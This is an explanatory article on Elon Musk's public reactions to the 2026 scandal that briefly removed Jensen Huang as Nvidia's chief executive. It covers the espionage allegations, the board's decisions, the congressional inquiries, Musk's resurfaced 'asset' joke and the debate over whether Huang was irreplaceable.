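# Elon Musk's public reactions to the Jensen Huang scandal

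## The scandal at Nvidia, from the first reports to Huang's return

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and owns the social network X, publicly backed Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, all through a scandal that put Huang out of his job for eleven days in November 2026. Huang had admitted being unfaithful to his wife. News organisations identified one of the women as Alice Huang, who is not related to him and who had been an executive at one of Nvidia's customers. They also reported that US officials believed she worked for Chinese intelligence. China rejects the charge, and nobody has proved it.

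Nvidia grew from a small gaming company into the top designer of artificial intelligence chips, according to AFP's *Five things to know about Nvidia* (2026). Its best-known products are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which AI companies buy in huge numbers to train and run their models. The US government treats the most advanced GPUs as a matter of national security, and its export controls limit the ability of users in China to buy or access them.

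Huang has led Nvidia for all of its 33 years. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he recalled that his parents sent him to the United States at nine and that he washed dishes at a Denny's restaurant while at high school in Oregon. He later studied electrical engineering and co-founded Nvidia. Musk is a customer and a friend. Lin (2026) collected his earlier remarks about Huang in *Jensen Huang is out at Nvidia*. In March 2026 Musk wrote that Tesla and SpaceX's AI business expected to keep buying Nvidia chips at scale, and in October, shortly before the scandal broke, he called Huang an old friend.

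### The first reports and the apology

The story began with a New York Times report about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud-computing company that bought Nvidia chips. Deutscher (2026) covered the report on October 29 in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by a Chinese spy*. According to the summary in *'Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot'* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026), US officials had been looking into whether Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen and top Megaspeed executive, was steering advanced chips to China. While watching her, they learned that she had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive. They reportedly concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset, meaning someone who supplies information or access to a spy service, knowingly or not.

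The Times also reported that President Donald Trump had been briefed on these findings and had chosen not to act because he was wary of disrupting Nvidia's sales and further complicating trade with China. Huang had considerable influence at the White House by then. He had successfully lobbied the administration to loosen restrictions on selling chips to China, and when officials were considering a ban, he and his wife had travelled to Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, to argue against it.

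Newspapers at first reported only a close relationship between Huang and a Chinese businesswoman. By November 7 US officials were calling it romantic, and Moon (2026), in *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO*, also relayed a claim that China's counterpart to the CIA had recruited her. The Republican leaders of three House committees asked Huang to explain his dealings with her, according to TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang*.

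Huang answered on Sunday, November 8, with an email to all staff, which the company released as Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*. He wrote that he had been unfaithful to his wife, that he had no excuse, and that colleagues and shareholders deserved better from him. He named no woman. On the national security concerns he wrote only that the board had opened an independent investigation and that he would cooperate fully.

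Nvidia's board issued its own statement the same day, saying it had confidence in Huang and "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. A committee of independent directors would examine the matter with outside lawyers. Because the investigation had not yet started, the statement reflected the directors' position that Sunday rather than any findings.

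On November 10 Nvidia's independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US Attorney in Manhattan, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to run the inquiry. Huang would keep leading the company during the inquiry but had no part in choosing the lawyers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang*, pointed out how long the directors had known Huang. Two of them, Tench Coxe and Harvey Jones, had served on the board with him since 1993, and the board's members had served a combined 161 years. Jones and another long-serving director, Brooke Seawell, held Nvidia shares worth a combined $1.86 billion in June. The board had no chair, and the company had no chief compliance officer.

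### The resignation

On Wednesday, November 11, the New York Times reported that Huang had also had a relationship with an Nvidia executive whom he managed directly. The affair had until then looked like a private failing with a possible intelligence problem, and this report made it a workplace matter as well. The same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that the board was preparing to remove him, and the directors reportedly met later that day to decide his future. According to Lin, Musk offered to hire Huang that evening, before the company had announced anything.

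On Thursday morning Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive while the board looked for a permanent successor inside and outside the company. Jones became Nvidia's first chair. The directors thanked Huang at length but did not say why he was leaving. Martin (2026) noted in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* that the announcement did not quote Huang.

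After the announcement, Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Huang had had an intimate relationship with a second Nvidia employee. Neither Huang nor the company had confirmed this when Lin wrote the next day.

Many journalists did not accept the word "resigned". *A red bra, an Nvidia flag and Trump's iconic rally pose* (Walker, 2026) described an ouster, and *Jensen Huang Is No Longer the Trillion Dollar Man* (Yildirim, 2026) described a unanimous one. Reports from the day before also pointed to an ouster. Huang could have both resigned and been forced out, since a chief executive who learns that the board wants him gone can resign before being dismissed. But the distinction matters for understanding Musk and other defenders of Huang, who were attacking a decision by the board, while the company's official account was that Huang had left of his own accord.

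### Trump and the reinstatement

On Monday, November 23, Nvidia announced that its directors had voted unanimously to restore Huang to all three of his posts. According to Walker, the board had earlier said that it would not bring him back. The directors said that a series of meetings had satisfied them about his candour and his ability to lead, and that input from "senior levels of the United States government" had made them confident that his return posed no national security risk. They did not identify the officials.

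Neither of these grounds came from the investigation that the board had commissioned two weeks earlier. The directors reinstated Huang before their lawyers had finished that investigation, though they repeated that it would be completed. Jones stayed on as chair, a new committee of independent directors would oversee export controls and national security, and the company began looking for a chief compliance officer.

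It is hard to tell from outside how much of this was Trump's doing. Yildirim wrote of the president's "self-declared intervention", and Walker of reported pressure from the administration. On December 3, Huang told senators that Trump had telephoned him twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to give the board assurances about his return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Together with the board's own reference to government input, these disclosures make it fairly clear that the administration helped Huang back into the job. They do not settle whether the directors would have reinstated him without that help.

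In public, Trump strongly supported Huang. On the day of the reinstatement, he called Huang a "Great Patriot and National Treasure" and wrote that the government had no reason to believe his return endangered national security. He added that the Attorney General had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. He also posted a doctored picture of Huang holding a red bra, in the pose Trump had struck after the attempt on his life in 2024, and told CNBC that the scandal might be a net positive for Huang. In the same round of posts, he urged Nvidia to keep examining its compliance with export controls. By November 25 he was calling a pardon an option, as Dina (2026) reported in *'I made some terrible mistakes'*, even though he had said the government had no evidence of a crime.

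On November 24, Huang apologised to his employees, told them he was in daily therapy, and acknowledged that his extramarital affairs had violated the company's code of conduct. The Irish Times covered the admission in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang apologises to staff* (2026). According to press reports that Yildirim summarised, Huang also announced a process for his direct reports to take complaints about his behaviour to the board.

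### The inquiries in Congress

The reinstatement annoyed members of both parties. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, promised an investigation and accused Trump of putting his own and his billionaire friends' financial interests before national security. Jamie Raskin, who will probably soon chair the House Oversight committee, made a similar promise. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted Huang and Nvidia's directors to testify publicly under oath.

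House members questioned Huang first, in a closed interview on December 1 with lawmakers from the Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on China that lasted nearly 12 hours. Afterward Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs Foreign Affairs, accused him of "willful blindness". *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) also reports Mast's claim that Huang had recanted his position on chip smuggling. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was interviewed for nine hours the next day. Mast told reporters that Teter had "absolutely" contradicted Huang, but *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026) does not specify on which points. Mast did believe that Teter had known nothing of the affair. Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, said Teter had testified in the same interview that Alice Huang once asked Jensen Huang for a job in government relations at Nvidia.

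The Senate Banking Committee held the public hearing on December 3. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened by saying that national security had been jeopardised and still was. The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, said the main questions were "not about who Mr. Huang slept with", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). She wanted to know how Huang had, in her view, spent years raising profits at the expense of national security, and why the government had let him.

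Much of the questioning therefore dealt with chips. Huang said that he did believe smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, at a point in the supply chain after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer makers. He described the difficulty of knowing who finally uses a chip when the users are not Nvidia's own customers. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, went back to the affairs and asked whether Huang had misled the board. Huang replied that he had not volunteered them and that the directors had not asked him directly until recently. Ricketts told him that he did not believe a word of it and called for subpoenas of the directors.

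More hearings are likely. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. On the day of Huang's testimony, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

### What Huang admits and what others allege

Huang has admitted to more than one affair and to breaking Nvidia's code of conduct. His written testimony is careful about Alice Huang, mentioning "interactions" with her in one paragraph and his infidelity in another without linking the two. News organisations have linked them. The Associated Press, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026), reported that he told House members he had not believed the woman with whom he had a relationship was a spy.

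The accounts of relationships with particular Nvidia employees come from news reports, some based on unnamed sources. Yildirim put the number of alleged affairs at four or more by November 24. The press also reported the plan to remove Huang before any official announcement. *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (The Business Times, 2026) cited one source who said that Alice Huang was living in Beijing with the knowledge of security officials there.

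The spying allegation comes from US officials, and journalists have reported it with varying confidence. Stanciuc wrote that intelligence agencies "have concluded" that Alice Huang was a spy, Lin that officials "reportedly believe" it, and Yildirim that some people believe it. An intelligence assessment is a judgement, often based on secret material, and officials can reach one with much less evidence than a court would need. Espionage has not been proven. A second allegation, that she used the relationship to help get Nvidia chips into China, is also unproven, although Yildirim described Megaspeed as blacklisted by late November.

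China denies that she was a spy. Huang denies ever giving her sensitive or confidential information, and says the US government never gave him a defensive briefing, a warning officials can give to someone a foreign intelligence service may be targeting. He also says that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believes Nvidia sold no restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them.

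When Trump and the Justice Department say they have no evidence against Jensen Huang, they are talking about his conduct and his company's, which leaves open what Alice Huang was doing. She could have worked for Chinese intelligence without Huang knowing it or telling her anything of value, so US officials can suspect her without thinking he is guilty of anything. A person could also defend Huang, as Musk did, without taking a position on her.

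### Musk's reactions in order of date

- October 2025: Musk posts a joke about espionage on X, a year before the first reports about Alice Huang. It recirculates during the scandal.
- November 2026: he endorses a post calling Huang irreplaceable.
- November 11, 2026: he replies that hiring Huang would be "an honor", the evening before Nvidia announces the resignation.
- Between the resignation on November 12 and the reinstatement on November 23: he signs Stand With Jensen, an online petition asking the board to take Huang back.
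- November 23, 2026: he celebrates Huang's return.

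## The October 2025 post: "If she's a 10, you're an asset"

Musk posted the joke on Thursday, October 23, 2025, a year before the first reports that a Chinese spy had targeted Huang. He was responding to a story in The Times of London, which had reported that female spies were waging "sex warfare" to steal Silicon Valley's secrets. Musk posted a screenshot of the headline on X with the comment "If she's a 10, you're an asset." *'If She's A 10, You're An Asset'* (Kharade, 2025) gives the date, and both it and NDTV's *Elon Musk's "If She's A 10" Remark On "Silicon Valley Sex Warfare" Report* describe the screenshot. According to Kharade, the post drew millions of views within hours. Many users replied with jokes, while others pointed out that the report raised a serious matter.

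A "10" is the top score when people rate someone's looks out of ten, and an "asset" here is a source for a spy service. Musk is addressing a man who works in technology and has attracted a woman he would rate a 10. Musk implies that she would have no ordinary reason to want the man and must be after what he knows, so the line is both a warning and an insult to him. It is also a pun, because "asset" is a compliment in everyday speech. NDTV wrote that Musk was referring to the latest meme, so the wording may not have been entirely his own.

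The line would be useless as a rule for spotting spies. Even if every spy service sent only very attractive women, nearly all very attractive women would still have nothing to do with spying. Musk presumably did not mean it as a rule, but some people took the underlying idea seriously in 2025, and The Times had found several of them.

### What the 2025 reports claimed

The Times reported that China and Russia were using honeytraps against people in American technology companies, including engineers, programmers and executives. A honeytrap is a romantic or sexual relationship that a spy service uses to obtain secrets or influence. Some of the women had supposedly married their targets and had children with them.

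The most prominent named source was James Mulvenon, chief intelligence officer of Pamir Consulting, which advises American businesses on the risks of dealing with China. He told the newspaper that he was getting "an enormous number" of sophisticated LinkedIn requests from the same type of attractive young Chinese woman. He also said that two Chinese women tried to enter a Virginia conference on the risks of investing in China without invitations. Staff turned them away, but they already had all the details of the event. TechSpot relayed his view that honeytraps put the United States at a disadvantage because American law and culture prevent it from using the same methods.

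An unnamed former counterintelligence official described a Russian woman who married an American colleague from an aerospace company and spied for many years. The official called this kind of lifelong operation "so prevalent". Jeff Stoff, a former national security analyst for the US government, said it was "the Wild West out there", a line several outlets repeated. But his broader complaint was that China was targeting startups, universities and research funded by the Defense Department, and that the government was doing too little about it.

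Alia Roza, a former Russian spy, also told the New York Post that Russian and Chinese intelligence used sex to steal technology secrets, according to Euromaidan Press' *Former spy reveals how Chinese, Russian agents seduce Silicon Valley specialists*. She thought technology workers were easy targets because they led isolated, stressful lives.

Much of the Times story covered methods that don't involve romance, but Musk's joke, like the headline, was only about seduction. Startup competitions with Chinese backing can require founders to hand over their intellectual property and personal information. Foreign investors can buy stakes in startups that receive Defense Department money, which gives them a view of early inventions and can block further government funding. Experts estimate that Chinese trade-secret theft costs up to $600 billion a year.

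### How strong the evidence was

The evidence for a wave of honeytraps in Silicon Valley was thin. Mulvenon himself had seen a stream of LinkedIn requests and two uninvited guests at a conference. Either could have been the start of an intelligence operation, but ordinary fraudsters also run many fake LinkedIn accounts, and he offered no proof of who was behind the requests or the conference visit. The claim became more definite as other outlets repeated it. NDTV reported Mulvenon as saying that women working as spies had recently targeted him with romantic or sexual tricks, which goes well beyond the details in his quoted remarks.

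The story of the Russian wife is more specific, but it comes from one unnamed former official, and the retellings don't name her or cite a court case. The official used the word "prevalent" but gave no numbers.

The firmer facts in the coverage were about espionage in general. In February 2025 a House committee had warned of more than 60 spying cases linked to China's Communist Party over four years, and a former intelligence officer thought the true number was much higher. NDTV does not say how many, if any, involved seduction. TechSpot's example of a proven theft was Klaus Pflugbeil, who went to prison in 2024 after trying to sell stolen Tesla battery technology at a trade conference in Las Vegas. He had worked for a Canadian company that Tesla bought, and TechSpot's account does not suggest that anyone seduced him. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), published eleven days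 after Musk's post by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, summarizes Chinese economic espionage as cyber intrusions, theft by insiders and technology transfer disguised as collaboration. The summary does not list seduction separately, although a seduced employee could become an insider who steals.

Wilkins made the sceptical case that same week in *If You're a Tech Worker With an Attractive Girlfriend*. He allowed that a few foreign operatives might be running such long deceptions, but he found it hard to tell whether the newspaper's sources were reporting facts or hunches. He traced the image of the trained seductress to Cold War propaganda, James Bond novels and sensational CIA memoirs. He argued that well-supported cases are rare and that even some famous ones are uncertain. For instance, Soviet authorities blackmailed the American anti-Communist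 Joseph Alsop after a seduction in Moscow, but it remains unclear whether they had planned the seduction. Wilkins also quoted Amanda Ohlke of the International Spy Museum, who said that no official data on honeytraps exist.

Better evidence that China uses the tactic at all came out a year later, when the Huang scandal led reporters to interview former intelligence officers. The officers told Frank Langfitt, for NPR's *What's a Honey Trap?* (2026), that China's Ministry of State Security routinely tries to recruit women, and occasionally men, for honeytraps. In one documented case, Katrina Leung, a Los Angeles businesswoman, earned $1.7 million from the FBI over 18 years of informing on China. She had affairs with two of the bureau's agents, and the bureau later determined that she was working for both sides. In another, a French diplomat began an affair in the 1960s that lasted nearly two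 decades with a male Peking opera performer he believed was a woman.

But the targets in those cases were FBI agents and a diplomat, so they are weak evidence about engineers in California. It is reasonable to believe that Chinese intelligence uses honeytraps and would be interested in people who know how to make advanced chips. The claim that honeytraps are common in Silicon Valley rests mostly on the word of people who work in security. They could be right, since a successful honeytrap stays secret and a company that finds one has good reason to keep quiet, but that secrecy also makes their claim very hard to check.

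### The suspicion that falls on Asian women

Wilkins also objected that some of the alarm might be plain sinophobia, and the replies to the Times story gave him some support. TechSpot reproduced two posts from October 23, 2025, the day of Musk's joke, neither of which included any evidence that anybody's wife was a spy. One pointed at the wife of Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, and the other called marriage to an Asian woman every billionaire's "final startup".

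The same jokes came back in November 2026 on a larger scale. One widely shared collage showed chief executives with their Asian partners. ABC News' *Asian American women feel the impact of Nvidia CEO affair scandal* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes several women, including May-lee Chai, an author who has written about the treatment of Asian women. Chai called the collage "disgusting" because it grouped these wives with a suspected spy. April Moh, the marketing chief of a financial technology company, knew of women in technology whose colleagues questioned them about laptop security when they visited China. Another woman had told Moh that people now jokingly asked her whether she was a spy. Misa Chien, who runs a network for Asian American women leaders, expected the news to affect opinions of women in senior jobs whether or not the allegation proved true.

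Chai said the stereotype has a long history. The Page Act of 1875 restricted immigration from Asia and specifically barred women coming for prostitution, and she said officials presumed that Chinese women were coming for that reason. By the early 20th century, Hollywood was casting Asian women as seductresses and spies. According to KQED's *For Some Asian Americans in Tech, Nvidia Scandal Ignites Fears of Blame*, some in the industry fear that people will project the threat of espionage onto Asian Americans in general, not only women.

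The best argument on the other side is that Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with intelligence collection. Nicholas Eftimiades, who spent more than 34 years with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, told NPR that this requirement dates from 2017 and that China takes a "whole of society approach" to spying. If he is right, a company cannot safely assume that only trained agents pose a risk. But a legal duty to help if asked doesn't show that someone has been asked, and NPR noted that the vast majority of Chinese people have nothing to do with intelligence gathering. The law is also no reason to suspect Americans of Chinese descent, let alone those of Korean or Japanese descent.

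Under a headline about foreign spies, Musk mentioned no nationality or behaviour and gave the woman's looks as the only ground for suspicion. A company can instead warn its staff to watch for behaviour such as odd requests for information or attempts to get into closed meetings.

### How the post came back in November 2026

Huang apologized publicly on Sunday, November 8, 2026, and people were sharing the joke again almost at once. The earliest known report of this came from the Telugu-language Indian news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026), which published a story at 10:45 a.m. on Monday in India, just after midnight in New York. Its headline means roughly "Nvidia controversy: Elon Musk's old comment goes viral again". The pun translated poorly because the Telugu version uses the ordinary word for property, which makes the man the woman's possession, and the writer had to explain what "asset" means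 to spies. Andhrajyothy treated the line as an ironic warning to people who know important technological secrets, and gave the 2025 newspaper report as background.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'If She's a 10, You're an Asset' Post Resurfaces* (2026) followed shortly after midnight, London time, on November 10. The full headline combined the joke with Huang's admission of infidelity and the "intelligence probe". Someone who read only the headline could easily have thought Musk was talking about Huang, although the line beneath it dated the post to October 2025.

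It is not clear who revived the joke. Andhrajyothy reported that it was going viral on social media but named nobody who had shared it and quoted no new comment from Musk. Musk does not appear to have reposted the joke or commented on its return. The joke was a small part of much wider mockery. Couto and Nag (2026), in *Nvidia CEO's Affair With Alleged Chinese Spy Is The Internet's Newest Meme*, gathered 20 posts making fun of Huang on November 10 and did not mention Musk's old line.

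Musk's post did not mention Huang or Nvidia, and the headline he was answering was about spies in Silicon Valley generally. People enjoyed the old post because it looked like a prediction. Couto and Nag noted that Jensen and Alice Huang had been photographed together at technology events in 2024 and 2025, which might make a reader wonder whether Musk had heard something, but there is no evidence that he had. The post therefore doesn't show what he thought of the scandal.

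### Whether the joke conflicts with Musk's support for Huang

Musk's reactions to the scandal itself were friendly. He endorsed a post calling Huang irreplaceable, and days later he replied that hiring him would be "an honor" (Landymore, 2026, *Jensen Huang Has Been Sacked by Nvidia*). This looks odd beside the joke. If a man in Huang's position is an asset, a foreign government has leverage over him or inside information about his company, and an employer who believed that would hesitate to hire him.

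Musk would be contradicting himself, though, only if he meant the joke as a serious claim, accepted the US officials' view of Alice Huang, and thought that a man targeted by a spy is no longer fit to run a company. Making the joke requires none of these. An asset can also be unwitting, which leaves room for sympathy. Trump told reporters that Jensen Huang had said he did not know she was a spy. If that is true, and if she was one, then he was deceived, like the man in Musk's joke, rather than a traitor, and people do stand by friends who have been deceived.

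Huang's value to Nvidia does not count against the joke's premise either, because spy services go after people who matter. The more irreplaceable he is, the better a target he makes. Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst, told NPR that honeytraps also serve to win a target's trust and shape how he thinks about China. On that view, a man could be useful to a foreign government without knowing it or giving away any secrets.

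Musk's tone changed a great deal, though he did not contradict himself. In 2025, with no particular man in mind, he treated a beautiful girlfriend as proof that a man had been compromised. A year later, US officials were reportedly making almost that accusation about a friend of his, and Musk's best-known replies praised how good the friend was at his job.

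## The claim Musk endorsed: that Huang was irreplaceable

On the day of the apology, Musk endorsed an X post by Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, that called Huang "one of the greatest entrepreneurs of this generation" and "irreplaceable for America's ...". Landymore says only that the endorsement came "days" before Musk's reply about hiring Huang. But the ID number of every X post encodes when it was posted, and the number of Musk's post corresponds to about 6:50 p.m. in New York on Sunday, November 8.

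The word "irreplaceable" was Maguire's, and Landymore does not quote Musk. Musk's endorsement has its own URL under his account, so it was probably a reply to Maguire or a repost with a comment rather than a like.

Musk endorsed the claim three days before the first report about an Nvidia employee, and he kept to his view after the report appeared. Within a week of the resignation he told the New York Times' DealBook Summit, "There's no one that can really replace Jensen", according to Webindia123's *No one can replace Jensen* (2026).

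Maguire's claim was about the United States' lead in AI, while Musk mostly talked about Nvidia. These claims are slightly different, because Nvidia could suffer badly from losing Huang without the country falling behind, if other American companies took over the business.

### The steps of the argument

Neither man set out the whole argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Huang made Nvidia the leading designer of AI chips.
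2. Nvidia's lead still depends on him personally, because nobody else has his relationships, knowledge and authority.
3. If he goes, Nvidia will weaken, and so will American AI, which relies heavily on its chips.
4. The board should therefore keep him.

Few people dispute the first step of the argument, that Huang's decisions helped make Nvidia successful. *Obituaries* (Thompson, 2026), a mock death notice for Huang's career, credits him with a long bet on CUDA, the software that lets programmers use Nvidia's graphics chips for other kinds of computing. Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2006, which almost killed the company. Huang promoted it for most of the next 16 years, until ChatGPT made clear what the chips were most useful for. He also bought Mellanox, whose technology links large numbers of chips together for training language models. Nvidia ended up with profit margins above 70%.

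Huang's great record does not by itself make him irreplaceable, since Nvidia would keep CUDA and Mellanox if he left. The argument therefore depends mostly on its second step.

Musk argued at the summit that Huang was irreplaceable because he "does the roles of several people", manages the supply chain, and eats street food in Korea and Taiwan with critical suppliers he has known for decades. He also said that many of Nvidia's staff had turned down better offers out of personal loyalty to Huang. Open Magazine's *Elon Musk Compares Jensen Huang to Michael Jordan* pointed out that Musk did not name any of these employees or suggest that any had decided to leave. The magazine thought the remark raised a real question for the board about how much of the apparent loyalty to Nvidia was loyalty to Huang.

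Thompson explains better than Musk why the supplier relationships might matter so much. Building AI computers takes many companies that depend on one another, and each risks a lot of money if it expands and the others don't. In a boom, the fear of missing out can get them all to invest at the same time. Thompson borrowed this idea from a book by Byrne Hobart and called Huang "a one-person coordination function". Huang travelled around Asia persuading reluctant suppliers that the AI boom was real, and he secured most of their output for Nvidia. A successor would inherit the contracts but might not be able to persuade the same people next time.

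Musk turned this into a prediction on November 14. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Musk says Nvidia's critical deals hinge on Jensen Huang personally* (2026) reproduced a market-news account's post that quoted him as saying that without Huang "at least some of those critical deals will be lost". The article took him to mean deals with customers. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says some of Nvidia's 'critical' deals could be lost* (2026) reported that he meant supply deals that depended on personal relationships, which fits better with what he said at the summit. Huang was back nine days later, so the prediction was never properly tested.

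Musk is a customer and an old friend of Huang's, so he is well placed to judge parts of this claim. But he also has an interest in the outcome, and he offered no figures or examples that an outsider could check.

### The investors' campaign

Other prominent people were defending Huang within hours of the apology. Bill Ackman, who runs the hedge fund Pershing Square, wrote on X that Huang was "an incredible human" and that everyone should support him and his family. Gavin Baker of the investment firm Atreides Management did not believe Huang would ever knowingly harm America or Nvidia. *Nvidia investors rush to keep Jensen despite private disappointment* (Mills, 2026) quoted both. Judging by the ID numbers of their posts, Ackman wrote about 70 minutes before Musk's endorsement and Baker about 50 minutes after it.

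Both men vouched for Huang's character, whereas Maguire argued that he was irreplaceable. A chief executive's decency and loyalty don't determine whether he can be replaced. Ackman later moved closer to Maguire's business argument when he criticised the board for failing to act in shareholders' best interest.

Mills found that investors were less enthusiastic in private. One technology investor who owned Nvidia shares called the affair "profoundly disappointing" but expected Huang to survive because the company was too important to the AI industry. Another worried about how much time Huang would have to spend answering investigators in Washington. Adam Johnson, a portfolio manager, said boards generally dismiss chief executives after affairs, but added, "I hope they don't." Musk, by contrast, told the DealBook audience that nobody would catch him saying one thing in public and another in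 private.

They feared key-man risk, the danger that a company depends too much on one person. Dan Ives, a well-known technology analyst, told clients that Nvidia's success and ambitions in AI were "heavily tied" to Huang staying. Joe Brusuelas, chief economist at the accounting firm RSM, went further and said a new chief executive could cause a "wholesale bursting" of the AI bubble. If the bubble was fragile enough for one resignation to burst it, other bad news presumably could too.

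The campaign grew as Huang's position worsened. On the evening before the resignation, Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, urged the board to keep him and said that dismissing him would be "Apple firing Steve Jobs level of idiocy", Lin reported. Sweeney credited Huang with driving successive eras of technology, from gaming graphics to AI supercomputers. After Huang resigned, the podcaster Lex Fridman called the resignation a huge mistake for America and for humanity, according to Internetua, a Ukrainian news site summarising a Bloomberg report.

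By November 16, Huang's allies had reportedly set up a "war room" to lobby for his return (Euronews, *Jensen Huang allies build 'war room' to lobby Nvidia return, report*, 2026). Baker and Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital wrote to the board asking for him back. Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of Uber, promised to bring a "wafer-encrusted megaphone" to Nvidia's headquarters and call for a walkout. Kalanick never had to carry out his plan, but he posted a picture of the megaphone on the day Huang came back, Constantin (2026) reported in *Musk, Altman, Ackman and Burry react to Jensen Huang's Nvidia return*.

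Aileen Lee, an investor at Cowboy Ventures, thought money explained much of the support. She told Bloomberg that Huang had made people a lot of money and they wanted him to keep doing so. She is probably right about many of them, but a financial motive does not make their judgement wrong. Shareholders lose money if they misjudge a chief executive, so they have good reason to think hard about what he is worth to the company. They have much less reason to think about harm to other people, such as a risk to national security.

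### The graveyards and the other objections

Lloyd Blankfein, the former chief executive of Goldman Sachs, answered talk that Huang was irreplaceable with a line often attributed to Charles de Gaulle, that the graveyards are full of indispensable men. *The Indispensable Man* (Geddry, 2026) reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, used the same line during Huang's closed interview with House members.

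The line is a good warning, because people often overrate leaders and organisations usually outlive them. But it only shows that institutions survive. Huang's defenders thought Nvidia would lose its lead, not that it would close, and a company can lose its lead and still be large and profitable.

While Huang was out, Harvey Jones, the new chair, told Bloomberg Businessweek that Nvidia would carry on without interruption and that its leaders fully trusted Colette Kress, the interim chief executive. A chair has to say something like that in a crisis, so it is weak evidence that Nvidia could do without Huang. At a technology conference in San Francisco on the day of the resignation, Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of the software company Databricks, called Huang's departure a blow to nearly everyone in the field except direct competitors. The New Indian Express' *'Opening for other players'*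 (2026) reports that he also said a lot now depended on the next chief executive. If so, a good enough successor could have limited the damage, which would mean Huang was very hard to replace rather than irreplaceable. Others at the conference were calmer about the industry's prospects.

The defenders relied heavily on comparisons. Musk compared Huang to Michael Jordan, asking the DealBook audience to imagine the Chicago Bulls dropping Jordan in the middle of a winning streak. Trump later compared Huang to Babe Ruth of the New York Yankees. Geddry replied that the Yankees won four World Series in a row from 1936 to 1939, after Ruth had left, although Ruth was near the end of his career by then. Jordan is a better case for Musk. After Jordan first retired in 1993, the Bulls won 55 games in the next season, only two fewer than in the season before, but they did not win another championship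 until he came back.

Sweeney's comparison can support either side of the argument. Apple forced Jobs out in 1985 and was close to bankruptcy when he returned in 1997. But after Jobs died in 2011, Apple became far more valuable under Tim Cook, who had previously run its operations. By then Jobs had built a management team that could carry on without him. A director would most want to know whether Huang had done the same, and the comparison doesn't show that.

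Thompson rates Huang highly but also gives reasons to think Nvidia's lead was shrinking anyway. Most developers now build on top of a language model and don't use Nvidia's CUDA software themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, learned to use chips from Amazon and Google and no longer depends on Nvidia. Language models also now write software well enough to make it easier for rivals to reproduce whatever advantage Nvidia gets from its software. Huang might handle these problems better than a successor would, but they developed while he was in charge.

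Huang's record on China also weakens the claim about America. He spent years arguing against limits on chip sales to China, and Thompson thinks Nvidia did the bare minimum to follow the letter of those rules. *Jensen Huang is Indispensable* (Rhodes, 2026), a satire published two days after the return, mocks the idea that the country needs Huang to beat China when Nvidia helps both sides in the race. The satire treats the spying allegation as settled, which it isn't, but its point about chip sales doesn't depend on that allegation. Huang's supporters can reply that selling to China keeps the world dependent on American technology, but another chief executive could pursue that trade policy too.

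Even if every claim about Huang's value were true, the board would not have to keep him, because the directors also had to weigh his conduct, the security questions and the example they would set for the rest of the company. Geddry notes that engineers regard a single point of failure as a design flaw. A board that believed nobody could replace its 63-year-old chief executive would have a strong reason to start preparing a successor, whatever it decided about the scandal.

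### What the share price can show

Nvidia's shares fell when Huang got into trouble and jumped when he came back, which looks like strong support for Musk's view. They fell nearly 10% in the first two trading days after the apology, according to ABC News' *What do Nvidia's stock struggles mean for your 401(k)?* (2026). John (2026) put the loss at $450 billion in *Nvidia has lost $450 billion since Jensen Huang admitted to an affair*, and The Jerusalem Post put it at $470 billion in *Nvidia faces $470 billion two-day wipeout, $1.7 trillion in market cap erased*. On the day Huang resigned, the shares opened down by as much as 14% but recovered most of that and closed 4.34% lower at $166.19, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026).

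On November 23, the day Huang returned, they rose by more than 30%. The next day they fell 5.86% to $155.38, according to Yildirim.

The shares fell 5.86% to $155.38, so they had closed at about $165 the day before ($155.38 ÷ 0.9414). If they had risen by more than 30% to reach that price, they were below about $127 before the rally ($165 ÷ 1.30). 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026) gives a rise of 31.05% to $164.50, which puts the starting price at about $125.50.

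The shares lost about 24% in the six trading days between Huang's resignation and his return, far more than on the day of the resignation. The rally then brought them almost exactly back to their closing price on the day he resigned.

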